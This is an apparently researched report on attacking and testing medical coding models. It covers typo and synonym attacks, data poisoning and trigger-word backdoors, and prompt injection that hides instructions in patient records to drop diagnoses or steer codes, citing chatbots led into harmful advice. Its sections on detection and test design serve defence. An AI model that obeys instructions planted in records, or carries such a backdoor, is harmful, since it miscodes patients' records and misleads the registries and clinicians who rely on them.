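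The five test tasks included deciding whether one medical sentence follows from another and sorting sentences from research abstracts into categories such as "methods" and "results", but none was clinical coding. Four attack programs edited the text. Typos and other letter changes lowered scores by an average of 21.0 points, from about 88, and word replacements lowered them by 18.9. Scores fell most on the sentence-sorting task, which is probably the most like coding, by an average of 25.2 points for letter changes and 22.8 for word replacements.

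Splitting words into fragments did not solve the spelling problem. Moradi and Samwald suggest this is because, as in the "carcinmoa" example, a typo produces fragments that were rare in the model's training data.

One of the attack programs, TextBugger, has a white-box and a black-box version, and comparing them shows how much access to the model's parameters helps an attacker. Averaged over all models and tasks, the models scored 66.0 after the black-box version changed letters and 67.5 after the white-box version did. With word replacements, they scored 69.4 after the black-box version and 67.9 after the white-box version. The paper concludes that white-box attacks generally did more damage, but for TextBugger the difference was small and depended on the type of edit. Keeping a model's parameters secret may therefore give little protection if an attacker can see its output scores.

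### Changing the codes in a patient's history

Some hospital models take codes rather than text as input. In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) attacked four models that predict when a patient will develop acute kidney injury. The patients had an average of 66 diagnosis and drug codes each, and the attack could add, remove or replace a code at any visit.

The search followed the same steps as an attack on text. It scored each change by its effect on the prediction and how similar the history remained, then applied the best-scoring changes first. New codes had to be closely related to existing ones within the code list and often occur with them in real histories. A separate neural network compared the old and new histories, and the attack stopped if their similarity fell below 0.90.

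The main measure was the c-index, the chance that the model puts two patients in the right order of risk. Random guessing would score 0.5. The attack lowered the c-index of one model, CoxCC, from 0.711 to 0.084, so it put nearly every pair in the wrong order. Random changes lowered it only to 0.641. The attack lowered the other three models' scores to between 0.057 and 0.069.

These models use the codes that coding models assign, so a coding error in effect edits the patient's history. The result for random edits suggests that scattered errors would do limited harm to their predictions, but that errors following certain patterns could do much more.

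### Near-perfect accuracy on garbled text

The most recent of these experiments has the most striking contrast between ordinary accuracy and attack results, but it is also the weakest evidence. In *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text*, Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana (2025) compared three models that sorted patients' descriptions of lung symptoms into eight categories: a transformer called MedBERT, a random forest (a traditional method that combines many decision trees) and a stack of several traditional methods. All three were about 99.98% accurate.

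The researchers then attacked each model on 1,000 texts with TextFooler, a black-box program that replaces influential words with similar ones. According to the abstract, the attack succeeded on 76.8% of texts for MedBERT, 28.7% for the traditional method and 5.2% for the stack. The results table gives 85.4% for MedBERT, which fits its accuracy of 14.6% after the attack. When the researchers used a different program to suggest replacement words, the success rate against MedBERT fell to 35.5%, so the ranking of the models may be more reliable than the percentages.

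The original texts contain strange wording even before the attack. In one, the patient has "a lung that is anticeremonial healthy", and others contain stray words such as "gastrolobium", a genus of plants. The texts look as if somebody had inserted random dictionary words into a smaller set of sentences. If near-copies of a sentence ended up in both the training and the test data, the models could score almost perfectly by recognising them. Maulana and colleagues call the accuracy "unrealistic" and mention leaked test data as a possible cause. A model that has memorised sentences could easily fail when a few words change, but that failure would be weak evidence about a model trained on real records.

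### Would a human coder still assign the same code?

A tester who counts edits that change the correct code as successful attacks will exaggerate the model's weakness.

Typos are the easiest case, since most human coders would understand "hypertnesion". Typos in abbreviations are riskier. One of Raja and Tuwani's typos turned "cabg", a coronary bypass, into "cbg", which can also stand for capillary blood glucose. The rest of that summary makes the meaning clear, but a shorter record might not.

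If a lung cancer report ended with three extra copies of "breast", a registrar would probably find that odd but still code it as lung cancer. In another experiment, Fatehi and colleagues replaced the name of every cancer type in every report with "breast". Micro F1 fell to 0.377, and they counted this as a successful attack. But a lung cancer report would then have said "breast" instead of "lung" throughout, so a registrar might well have coded it as breast cancer too.

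Synonym attacks have the same problem, though it is less obvious. In an example from Moradi and Samwald, "acute STEMI" (a type of heart attack) became "severe STEMI". The change may not matter there, but it would for an adult with bronchitis, because ICD-10 has one code for acute bronchitis and another for bronchitis that the doctor has not described as acute or chronic. In an example from Maulana and colleagues, the attack changed "mucus" to "pus", and the model's answer changed from an obstructive lung disease to an infectious one. Pus is a sign of infection, so the new answer was arguably better.

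The edits to patient histories are even harder to defend as label-preserving. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues' attack most often added the code for a heart attack. Their paper cites evidence that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold, so a good model should change its prediction when that code appears.

Attack programs make these mistakes because they judge words to be similar if they appear in similar contexts. "Left" and "right" occur in much the same sentences, as do "benign" and "malignant", so a program can treat each pair as near-synonyms. A similarity score for the whole text doesn't help much in a long report, because changing one word hardly changes the score. *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions*, which tested a model on colonoscopy and pathology reports, avoided the problem by using typos instead of synonyms, on the grounds that a term like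 "adenoma" has no exact equivalent.

Coding rules can also distinguish between words that most people would treat as interchangeable. American cancer registries generally count a "probable" carcinoma as reportable but not a "possible" one, so only someone who knows the rule would reject an edit that swaps the two words.

The studies relied on edit limits, word lists and similarity scores to keep the meaning the same. A more convincing check would be to have human coders code the edited records without seeing the originals. They should also code some unaltered records, because coders disagree about those too. Suppose an attack changes the model's code on 100 records, and the coders disagree with the original code on 25 of the edited records and on 10 of 100 unaltered ones. Then roughly 15 of the attack's successes came from edits that changed the correct code, and about 85 were real failures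 of the model.

A model can also be too stable. A model that labeled every report "cancer" would have perfect worst-case recall, because no edit could make it miss a case. Tests with edits that change the correct label can detect this. *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text* uses pairs of texts that differ in one respect that changes the label, such as whether the writer has a symptom now or had it in the past. Its measure, *flip accuracy*, is the share of pairs in which the model gets both texts right. The model that always answers "cancer" would have a flip accuracy of zero.

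### What the attacker would need

The experiments also assume very different kinds of access. The last column below gives a judgement of which actor from the previous section comes closest to having that access.

| Attack | What the attacker must see | What the attacker must change | Closest real actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos (Raja and Tuwani) | The model's gradients and the correct codes | Up to 30 chosen words in each record | A software vendor |
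| Added cancer names (Fatehi and colleagues) | The list of cancer types | The same few words in every report | A laboratory, or an intruder in its feed |
| Black-box typos and synonyms (Moradi and Samwald) | The model's scores, many times per text | A few chosen words in each text | A billing firm that can query the model |
| Codes in a history (Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues) | The model's predictions and the patients' true outcomes | Codes from several visits | A hospital insider |

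Adding cancer names requires the least access, since one change to a report template would be enough. It would also be easy to detect. If most of a laboratory's reports were suddenly coded as breast cancer, the change would show in its monthly counts, and the pathologists would see the extra words in their own reports. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to alter only a few reports or use a rarer cancer.

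Black-box searches need many queries. An attack on a 1,400-word summary would take about 10,400, with 1,400 to rank the words and 9,000 to try 300 typos for each of 30 words. That is too many for a clerk to run by hand, but a script could run them if the software allowed it. A laboratory normally could not run this attack, because a registry doesn't send back scores for the reports it receives.

Hospitals want coding tools to explain their suggestions, for example by highlighting the words behind each code. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security risks in healthcare AI, warns that such explanations could create new ways to attack a coding system. An attacker would get the ranking in the first step of the search from the highlighted words, without any extra queries.

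The attackers' goals are also unrealistic in most of these experiments. A hospital trying to raise its payment wants to add one particular code and keep the others correct so that the bill looks normal. Raja and Tuwani's attack only made the top five codes less accurate, which could just as easily lower the payment. None of the studies measured how often truthful wording could produce a chosen, better-paying code, so the main threat in the hospital example remains untested.

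### Older networks and current models

The two experiments closest to clinical coding used small networks from before 2023, but they are still relevant because some cancer registries use networks of the same general design. The registries' networks may handle misspellings better, though. Fatehi and colleagues trained theirs on about 5,100 reports. Kentucky's vocabulary came from a far larger collection and includes every word that occurs at least five times in it, so common misspellings probably have their own numbers. It is unknown whether three extra copies of "breast" would mislead Kentucky's model, but a registry could test this in an afternoon.

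There is a gap in the evidence on current large language models. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no attack experiment from 2025 or 2026 on a model that assigns diagnosis, tumour or cause-of-death codes, though such experiments may exist.

Typos are probably less of a problem for large language models than for the older networks, because their training text contains a huge number of misspellings. Wording may still matter. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that ICD-10 assistants were sensitive to documentation style in early trials in working coding departments. An attacker would exploit a similar sensitivity, although these trials involved ordinary use and not attacks.

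Researchers have tested recent models on related tasks. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) tested language models on medical exam questions with typos, numbers written as words and rearranged sentences. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) attacked a classifier that sorts research papers by type. Attacks succeeded 19.9% of the time against even the most resistant version, which its developers had trained to withstand such edits.

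Recent language models can also make the opposite error and miss an edit that matters. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) replaced medical terms in radiology reports and checked whether the models' summaries changed to match. GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the new term in about 40% of cases, partly reflected it in about 42%, and did not reflect it at all in the remaining 18%. A coding model with this weakness might appear stable under attack but still assign the usual code to a report with an unusual diagnosis.

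Unlike the older classifiers, language models may also follow instructions hidden in a record. An attacker who can exploit this weakness doesn't need to search for the right typo.

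## Corrupted training data and instructions hidden in records

An attacker who can alter a model's training data can create a weakness instead of searching for one. If the model is a large language model, the attacker may not need access to the training data, because a sentence in the record that reads like an instruction might be enough to change the code the model assigns.

Most experiments with corrupted training data or hidden instructions used tasks other than clinical coding, such as predicting deaths, giving medical advice or answering multiple-choice questions. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no backdoor experiment on a model that assigns ICD codes.

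### How a trigger phrase gets into a model

*Data poisoning* means corrupting training records or labels so that the trained model makes errors. The simplest method is to change labels. If half of a registry's gum cancer reports carry a false "non-reportable" label, the model learns to miss gum cancers. A test on correctly labelled reports would show low recall for gum cancers.

A *backdoor* is harder to detect. The attacker picks a *trigger*, a word or phrase that rarely occurs in ordinary reports, inserts it into some of the training reports, and gives those reports the label the attacker wants. The trained model then assigns that label whenever the trigger appears and works normally otherwise.

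The invented breast cancer report from the scoring example had a total, z, of 2.0, which gave it a 0.88 probability of being reportable. Suppose an attacker adds a made-up bench number to 250 cancer reports in the training data and labels them non-reportable. The other words in those reports point towards cancer, so the model can fit the false labels most easily by giving the bench number a large negative weight, say −5.0. If the bench number later appears in the breast cancer report, z falls to −3.0 and the probability to 0.05. Reports without the number keep roughly the same scores, so recall on an ordinary test set hardly changes.

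Holding out a random fifth of the same data for testing doesn't help detect the poisoning. About 50 of the 250 poisoned reports would be in the test set with their false labels, and wrong answers that match those labels would count as correct.

### How many altered records an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so reporting altered records as a percentage of the training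 data, as papers on poisoning often do, makes a large data set look safe.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in *fine-tuning*, the shorter stage in which developers adapt an existing model to a task. The team fine-tuned one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, probably because clean examples don't contain the trigger and so give the model no information about it. The models also behaved normally when they received a phrase similar to the trigger, so testers can't expect to find a backdoor by trying similar phrases.

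The Kentucky registry's model was built from 1,380,533 reports, so 250 would be about one in 5,500. Nobody has tested whether that would be enough to poison it. The model is far smaller than these language models and chooses a label instead of writing text, so it might need more poisoned reports or fewer. A made-up trigger word would also have to occur often enough to enter the model's vocabulary.

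Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. This is weaker evidence about hospitals than it seems, because although their summary table lists uses such as clinical documentation, the language-model experiments behind the table used standard language data sets or simulated feedback.

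Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical health-care scenarios. In one, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics with scripted symptoms over 12 to 18 months, so that AI scribes write poisoned data into real patient records. They estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000 and rate their confidence in the scenario as low. Their estimate that poisoning commonly goes unnoticed for 6 to 12 months is also expert judgement.

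### Backdoors in models that read clinical notes

The closest experiment to hospital coding is in *BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024), although its models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. The researchers used intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston collection also used in the typo experiment on discharge summaries. They trained four transformers on 14,068 hospital stays, some of which contained a short trigger and a false outcome. The AUC columns show results for unaltered notes, and guessing would score 0.5.

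| Model | AUC without backdoor | AUC with backdoor | Success rate of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoberta | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

A hospital that looked only at AUC would have had no reason to reject any of the backdoored models and would have preferred the backdoored BioRoberta to the clean one.

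The success rates may overstate the trigger's effect, because they include every triggered record that received the attacker's label, even if the model would have got it wrong anyway. Only 359 of the 3,107 test patients died, so a model that always predicted survival would be right 88% of the time. The backdoored ClinicalBERT that turned deaths into survivals was right on 89.5% of unaltered notes, so it may have missed many deaths without the trigger. The result for the opposite backdoor, which turned survivals into deaths, is more convincing. It also succeeded 90.3% of the time, and judging from that model's overall accuracy, it would have mislabeled at most about 12% of survivors without the trigger.

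The attack also required changes to the training program as well as to the records. Lyu and colleagues modified the program so that parts of the network would concentrate on the trigger. A model supplier could do this, but a laboratory that only sends reports could not.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of them labelled text, as a coding model does, by sorting messages into "safe" and "unsafe". A single added word made them label harmful messages as safe. Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. However, poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most of the models and at least 1% for all of them. At 1%, an attacker in Kentucky would have to alter nearly 14,000 reports.

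A trigger can be made of patient measurements instead of words, so a check for odd phrases would not find it. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) describes one designed to resemble real medical data.

### How far this resembles a registry

In all these experiments, the attacker controlled both the text and the label. In a registry, the laboratory writes the text and a registrar usually assigns the label, so an attacker would need access to a report template and to either the correction queue or the training database.

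A laboratory acting alone could attempt a weaker attack. It could put an unusual phrase only in benign reports, which registrars would correctly label non-reportable, and later add the phrase to a cancer report. The model would probably rely little on the phrase, because other words already identify the benign reports. However, a model can also learn this kind of association by accident. If a laboratory uses one template for screening biopsies, nearly all of them benign, and another for cancer surgery, the model may learn to treat the screening template as a sign of no cancer. It might then miss cancers in screening biopsies, or many more if the laboratory starts using that template for everything.

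A model that someone else trained could also contain a backdoor. Clinical researchers often build on shared language models, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out. Kentucky avoided this risk by training its network from scratch. For teams that do use shared models, an important open question is whether a backdoor survives further training. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poisoned text through the data. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the full later training that commercial models receive.

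### When a model's own codes return as training data

A registry can corrupt its own training data without any attacker. If a model codes some records automatically and developers later retrain it on the whole database, the training labels will include its earlier errors.

Suppose a registry has 50 correctly labelled gum cancer reports. In its first year, a model codes another 100. It codes ten correctly and 90 as "mouth, not specified". All 100 scores are above the threshold, so nobody checks them. The database now contains 60 gum cancers with the right label and 90 with the wrong one, and a model trained on it will probably learn to label them all "mouth, not specified".

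Testing on the same database makes this worse. A model that labelled all 150 reports "mouth" would agree with 60% of the labels, while a perfect model would agree with only 40%, so the registry would choose the wrong model.

Labels that a person has approved can have the same problem. If a busy coder accepts the model's suggestion without reading the record, the database lists the model's code as a human one. Developers can't tell these codes from independent human codes unless the software records whether the coder saw a suggestion before choosing.

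The direct evidence on retraining a model on its own output comes from outside clinical coding. *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* reports a test on a model that outlines the spinal cord in scans. After the researchers retrained the model on its own uncorrected outlines, it underestimated the cord's average cross-sectional area on all six types of scan, and its measurements varied more from one type to another.

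Text models can lose rare diseases in the same way. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) trained language models on real clinical notes, then trained each of four later generations only on notes written by the previous generation. Rare pathologies disappeared from the notes. The models also became more confident in their own text while getting worse at reproducing real medical language. This is a worst case, because a registry would normally keep its original human-coded records in the training data.

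Kentucky's training data had a less obvious feedback loop. The team left out reports that a model had rejected and nobody had checked, but the human-labelled reports had also passed through a filter, either the outside company's or the Seattle model. If a filter always rejected a certain kind of cancer report, that kind would be missing from the new model's training data, even though a registrar had sorted every report in it. The filters also raised the proportion of reportable reports. Hands and colleagues had 1.9 reportable reports for every non-reportable one in the training data, but only about 0.6 in the test set that imitated the incoming stream.

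*Medical machine learning operations*, a paper on radiology, suggests having people label a small random subset of cases to check whether a model is getting worse.

### Checking the training data and the model

Auditing a random sample of labels works well for measuring common errors but poorly for finding poisoned reports. If 250 of 1,380,533 reports are poisoned, an audit of 600 has about a 10% chance of including one or more. A targeted search is more promising. An evaluator can list the training reports whose label contradicts the diagnosis in the text, then check whether those reports share an odd phrase, a sender or the person who entered the label.

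An evaluator with access to the model can also search for the trigger directly. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 vocabulary entries to about 150 messages and ranked the entries by how often they changed the model's behaviour. This method found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, while three more complex search methods never found it. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the result doesn't show that an evaluator could find an unknown phrase.

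For a registry with Kentucky's vocabulary, trying every word on 150 reports would take about 17.7 million classifications, or about five hours at 1,000 a second. There are almost 14 billion two-word phrases, so an evaluator could try only a selection, such as phrases from templates. A word that changes many codes is suspicious if it has no bearing on the diagnosis, such as a room number. Words like "benign" will change many codes for good reasons.

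Unusually high confidence is another possible sign, and it matters because reports with high confidence scores can bypass human coders. *BackFlush* (2026) describes one detector that looks for such confidence and another that tracks changes in a model's parameters between saved versions. According to the paper, the first becomes impractical with large vocabularies, and the second treats poisoning early in training as normal. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the answers of several models or versions and investigating disagreements that cluster in one group of patients. They have not validated this method, and a change in medical practice could produce a similar pattern.

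The supplier's records may be more useful than any of these tests. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) lists conditions that make poisoning a health-care system possible: access to the training data or pipeline, scheduled retraining, and a lack of filtering. An evaluator can ask who can add or change training records, when the model will next be retrained, and what checks happen before then. The supplier should also be able to produce three records.

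| Record | What it should contain | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Sender, date and earlier filters for each training record; the source of any model the supplier started from | A large batch with no known sender; only filtered records |
| Label history | Who or what assigned each label, whether that person saw a suggestion first, and every later change | Accepted suggestions listed as human codes; one account changing many labels to the same code |
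| Version log | Training data, settings, threshold and test results for every version, with saved copies | Retraining with no list of added records; a rare code that shrinks after each update |

### Why a language model may obey a record

A conventional classifier processes a sentence addressed to the software like any other text. The sentence may shift the scores, but the classifier cannot carry out a request.

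A large language model receives the developer's instructions and the patient's record as one sequence of tokens. It is trained to follow instructions, and an instruction inside the record looks much like one from the developer. Developers can mark where the record begins and train the model to prioritize their own instructions. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the record, but it could still follow them.

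*Prompt injection* is text inside a record that a language model treats as an instruction rather than as data. The text might tell the model to leave out a diagnosis or prefer a certain code. It could be in a template footer, a patient's message or print too small for a person to notice. A human coder would ignore it and assign the same code, so the altered record counts as an adversarial example.

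Deleting every sentence that sounds like a command would not solve the problem of hidden instructions, because a model needs some of those sentences to code records correctly. For example, an amended pathology report may tell the reader to disregard the earlier diagnosis of a tumour.

### Prompt injection in medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and chatbots. In half of them, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment, to make the model recommend something unsuitable. Some used details of the patient's case, and others cited invented research. The team ran each of the 12 medical scenarios three times on each model.

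| Model | Harmful recommendation after injection | Recommendation still present two turns later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude-3-haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Overall, the attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without it, the models made such recommendations in 4 of 108. In October 2025 the team also tried to make three larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. This worked in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With only five attempts per model on one scenario, the true success rate could be as low as about half even where every attempt succeeded. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

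These results concern advice, and a coding tool might do better or worse. The hidden instructions arrived as part of the user's own message, which a chatbot should normally follow. A coding tool can present the record as material to process, which might make its model more likely to ignore instructions there. But developers train models to avoid dangerous advice, and Claude-3-haiku never recommended thalidomide in its three attempts. A request for a slightly more expensive diagnosis code doesn't look dangerous, so those safeguards might not block it. Even obviously dangerous requests sometimes succeed. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* notes that carefully worded prompts can still deceive commercial models with many safeguards.

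A more relevant experiment would put the instruction in the record. In *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, Harada (2026) tested a model that played a patient for medical students to question, using a design that could carry over to coding. The test covered clean input, ordinary noise, and direct and indirect contamination with instructions. Harada ran both types of contamination with and without a defence. This design makes it possible to measure the defence's effect separately and to tell whether the model is following the instructions or is generally weak with messy text.

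### False details and poisoned reference material

An attacker can also plant a false detail that contains no instruction. Whether the model is wrong to code it depends on where the detail appears. If the doctor's final diagnosis falsely lists diabetes, a human coder would code diabetes too, and the fault is in the record. If a patient's message mentions a disease she read about online, a human coder would not code it, and the model shouldn't either. A tester should therefore plant details in places that coding rules tell people to ignore, such as a relative's history or a diagnosis the doctor has ruled out.

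Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) included two similar tests in *CLINIC*, a set of 28,800 medical questions and tasks in 15 languages. One added a confident but wrong suggestion to a multiple-choice question, and the other added irrelevant medical text. They tested 13 models but combined these results with those of other tests, so there is no separate result for either. In the combined scores that include the wrong suggestions, specialised medical models generally did worse than large general-purpose ones, so a hospital can't assume that a model trained on medical text will be harder to mislead. None of the tasks involved assigning codes.

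Some language models also look up reference material before they answer, which for a coding tool could be guidelines or previously coded records. Anyone who can edit that material can influence the codes without retraining the model or changing the record being coded. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this kind of attack on systems that use medical images and text. The attack was more successful when poisoned entries made up a larger share of the reference material, but even a small share had a noticeable effect.

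### Checking a language-model coder

An evaluator should look for:

- text addressed to software instead of a clinician, including text that is invisible on the screen;
- the same unusual sentence in the records of many unrelated patients;
- a code that nothing in the record supports, or an answer that contains something other than codes;
- a code that changes when the evaluator removes a sentence no human coder would use.

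To investigate instructions hidden in records, the evaluator needs the exact text the model received, because the version on a coder's screen may leave out hidden or converted text. The supplier should keep this text with the model's unedited answer and any reference material the model looked up. The version log should include the developer's instructions and the date of every change to them. If another company runs the language model, the log should also include that model's exact version, since an update could change how it responds to the same record.

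The data-origin record should show which parts of each note came from a clinician, a patient, a template or an AI scribe. The reference library's label history should show who coded each example and who has edited it since.

Omitted diagnoses are the hardest to find. If a hidden instruction makes the model leave out a diagnosis, the record may still support all the remaining codes, so nothing will look unusual. An evaluator can find the missing code only by having someone code the record without seeing the model's answer.

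## How to run an adversarial test of a coding model

An adversarial test is worth running because a model that is accurate on ordinary records can still be very inaccurate in the worst case, some coding errors have serious consequences and come in clusters, and faults are cheaper to fix before a model goes into use.

### The case for testing

Suppose coders would accept any of 300 edits to each of 1,000 cancer reports, and exactly one of the 300 makes the model miss the cancer. A tester who makes one random edit per report will see about three misses, while a tester who tries every edit will see 1,000. Random edits measure how the model handles a typical edit, so a registry can learn very little from a good score on them about how it handles the most harmful one.

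Models that read medical images have gaps of this kind. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) misled a tumour detector whose AUC was above 0.95 with changes that trained pathologists could not see. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), changing pixel intensities by at most 2.1%, the smallest change tested, cut a model's accuracy on 150 images from 89.3% to 62.0%. These figures don't carry over to text, but typos in discharge summaries also did far more damage in words chosen by gradient than in randomly chosen ones.

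Evidence from Kentucky supports the second premise, about clusters. The four real misses that Hands and colleagues found in their sample were a benign brain condition, a rare head and neck cancer, a condition of the renal pelvis (where the kidney drains) and a malignant cervical condition. All four were rare kinds of case, so a test that samples records in their natural proportions would include few like them.

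The third premise rests more on arithmetic than on measurements. If a model has rejected 60,000 reports by the time somebody notices that it misses certain cancers, rereading them at one minute each takes 1,000 hours, and the registry may also have to correct published figures. If somebody finds the same fault before release, the supplier retrains the model before the registry has missed any cases.

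Random typing errors did little damage, and scattered errors may never produce the worst case, but an abbreviation in a laboratory's template can affect many reports at once. The test is therefore worth running even if a harmful template is unlikely. If there is a 5% chance each year that a laboratory adopts a wording that hides 200 cancers, the registry misses ten a year on average, although in any given year it misses either none or 200.

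An ordinary reliability test may be enough, without an adversarial one, where the possible loss is small. This is the case if a person reads every record and the model only suggests codes, or if the likely errors only record the wrong part of the breast.

### Choosing the errors and the permitted edits

The tester takes the worst few errors from the ranking by harm and writes each down as a specific event. A registry might write, "The system marks a melanoma report non-reportable and nobody reads it." A hospital might write, "The main diagnosis changes to one that pays more."

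The attack should then aim to cause that event. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, compared attacks meant to cause any wrong answer with attacks that pushed the model towards diseases that rarely occur alongside the patient's real one. One model still ranked the right disease first on 13.8% of images under the general attack, but on only 2.7% under the attack aimed at these riskier errors.

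Next, human coders decide which edits the attack may make. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort the usual limits into four kinds: the text must keep its meaning, stay grammatical, remain close to the original in its letters or words, and not look altered. For a coding model, an edit should count as keeping the meaning if the correct code stays the same. Grammar matters less, because doctors often write in fragments.

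These limits can largely determine the result. Morris and colleagues tightened them on TextFooler, the word-replacement program, until human judges agreed that the meaning was preserved. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The judges read film and business reviews, so the drop for clinical text could be larger or smaller.

A registry can find candidate edits in its own files by listing the ways its laboratories write the same diagnosis, along with their common misspellings, headings and footers. A list of typos alone would miss differences in phrasing between laboratories and changes in the electronic message format, and Hands and colleagues plan to test the Kentucky model against both.

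Two coders then mark each candidate edit as safe in any report, safe under a stated condition, or unsafe. "Ca." for "carcinoma" is probably safe in any diagnosis line. "MM" for "malignant melanoma" is safe only if nobody could mistake it for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Unsafe edits are still useful for making the pairs of reports that measure flip accuracy. Finally, the tester sets a maximum number of edits per report.

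### Choosing the records, and how many

The records should come from the production-matched test set and from many laboratories or hospitals, with one record per patient and extra records for each code the test is meant to protect. The X-ray model ranked the right disease first on 13.8% of attacked images from one collection, 34.4% from a second and 3.3% from a third, so a test at only one site could have given a misleading estimate of its accuracy under attack.

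The number of records limits what a good result can prove. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent records is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

A tester who finds no misses in 1,000 records can claim a miss rate below 0.3%, but finding none in 50 records of a rare cancer only supports a claim that the rate is below about 6%. Even one or two misses weaken the claim considerably.

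| Records tested | Upper limit with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The formula assumes independent records. Trying 1,000 edits on one report attacks that report more thoroughly but still counts as one record. Reports from the same laboratory are not fully independent either, because they share a template and tend to fail together. A rough correction divides the number of records by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per laboratory and ρ is the correlation between failures at the same laboratory. For 1,000 reports from 20 laboratories and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9. The sample is then equivalent to about 169 independent reports, and a test with no misses supports a miss rate below 1.8% instead of 0.3%.

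For rare cancers, a registry can add reports from earlier years or from another registry. Invented reports can reveal faults, but they can't be used to measure a miss rate, because nobody knows how often similar reports arrive.

### Running the attacks

Before altering anything, the tester saves the system's answer to every test record, and coders check the labels, because a wrong label can make a correct answer look like a failure. In Kentucky, a team reread 30 apparent false alarms and found that nine clearly described something reportable.

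The attacks then follow in order of the access they need, and their combined misses give the worst-case recall.

*Random edits* are the control. A program picks them by chance from the same list of permitted edits, with the same limit per report. Running several rounds shows how much damage ordinary variation would do.

The next step is to run *black-box attacks*, using both programs and people to search for harmful edits. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), paid volunteers who reworded texts by hand misled a classifier more often than two of the automated attacks and less often than two others. A registrar has an advantage over those volunteers because she has seen abbreviations that a synonym program would never produce.

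A lack of computing time should rarely rule out *white-box attacks*. Raja and Tuwani needed 8 to 16 hours to attack 1,725 discharge summaries on a graphics processor that was already old in 2020. Getting the supplier's permission is more likely to be the obstacle.

The last attack is *fitted to the safeguards*. A spelling corrector undoes most typos, so a test that uses only typos will make the system look safe. A fitted attack instead uses abbreviations that the corrector leaves alone and misspellings that it changes to the wrong term. If the system abstains when its confidence is low, the tester has to search for wrong answers with high confidence, because uncertain reports go to a person. If two models must agree before the system assigns a code, the tester searches for edits that make both choose the same wrong code.

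Each edited record should enter the system as an incoming message, as a real record would. It then passes through text extraction, spelling correction, the model and the confidence threshold, and the tester notes whether the system coded it correctly, coded it wrongly or sent it to a person. The tester should count records sent to a person separately from misses, because an edit that sends people thousands of extra reports could overwhelm the staff.

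### Checking that the labels survived

A type of edit that coders approved in general can still change the correct code for a particular report. The altered reports on which the attacks succeeded should therefore go through the blind check described earlier, mixed with unaltered ones.

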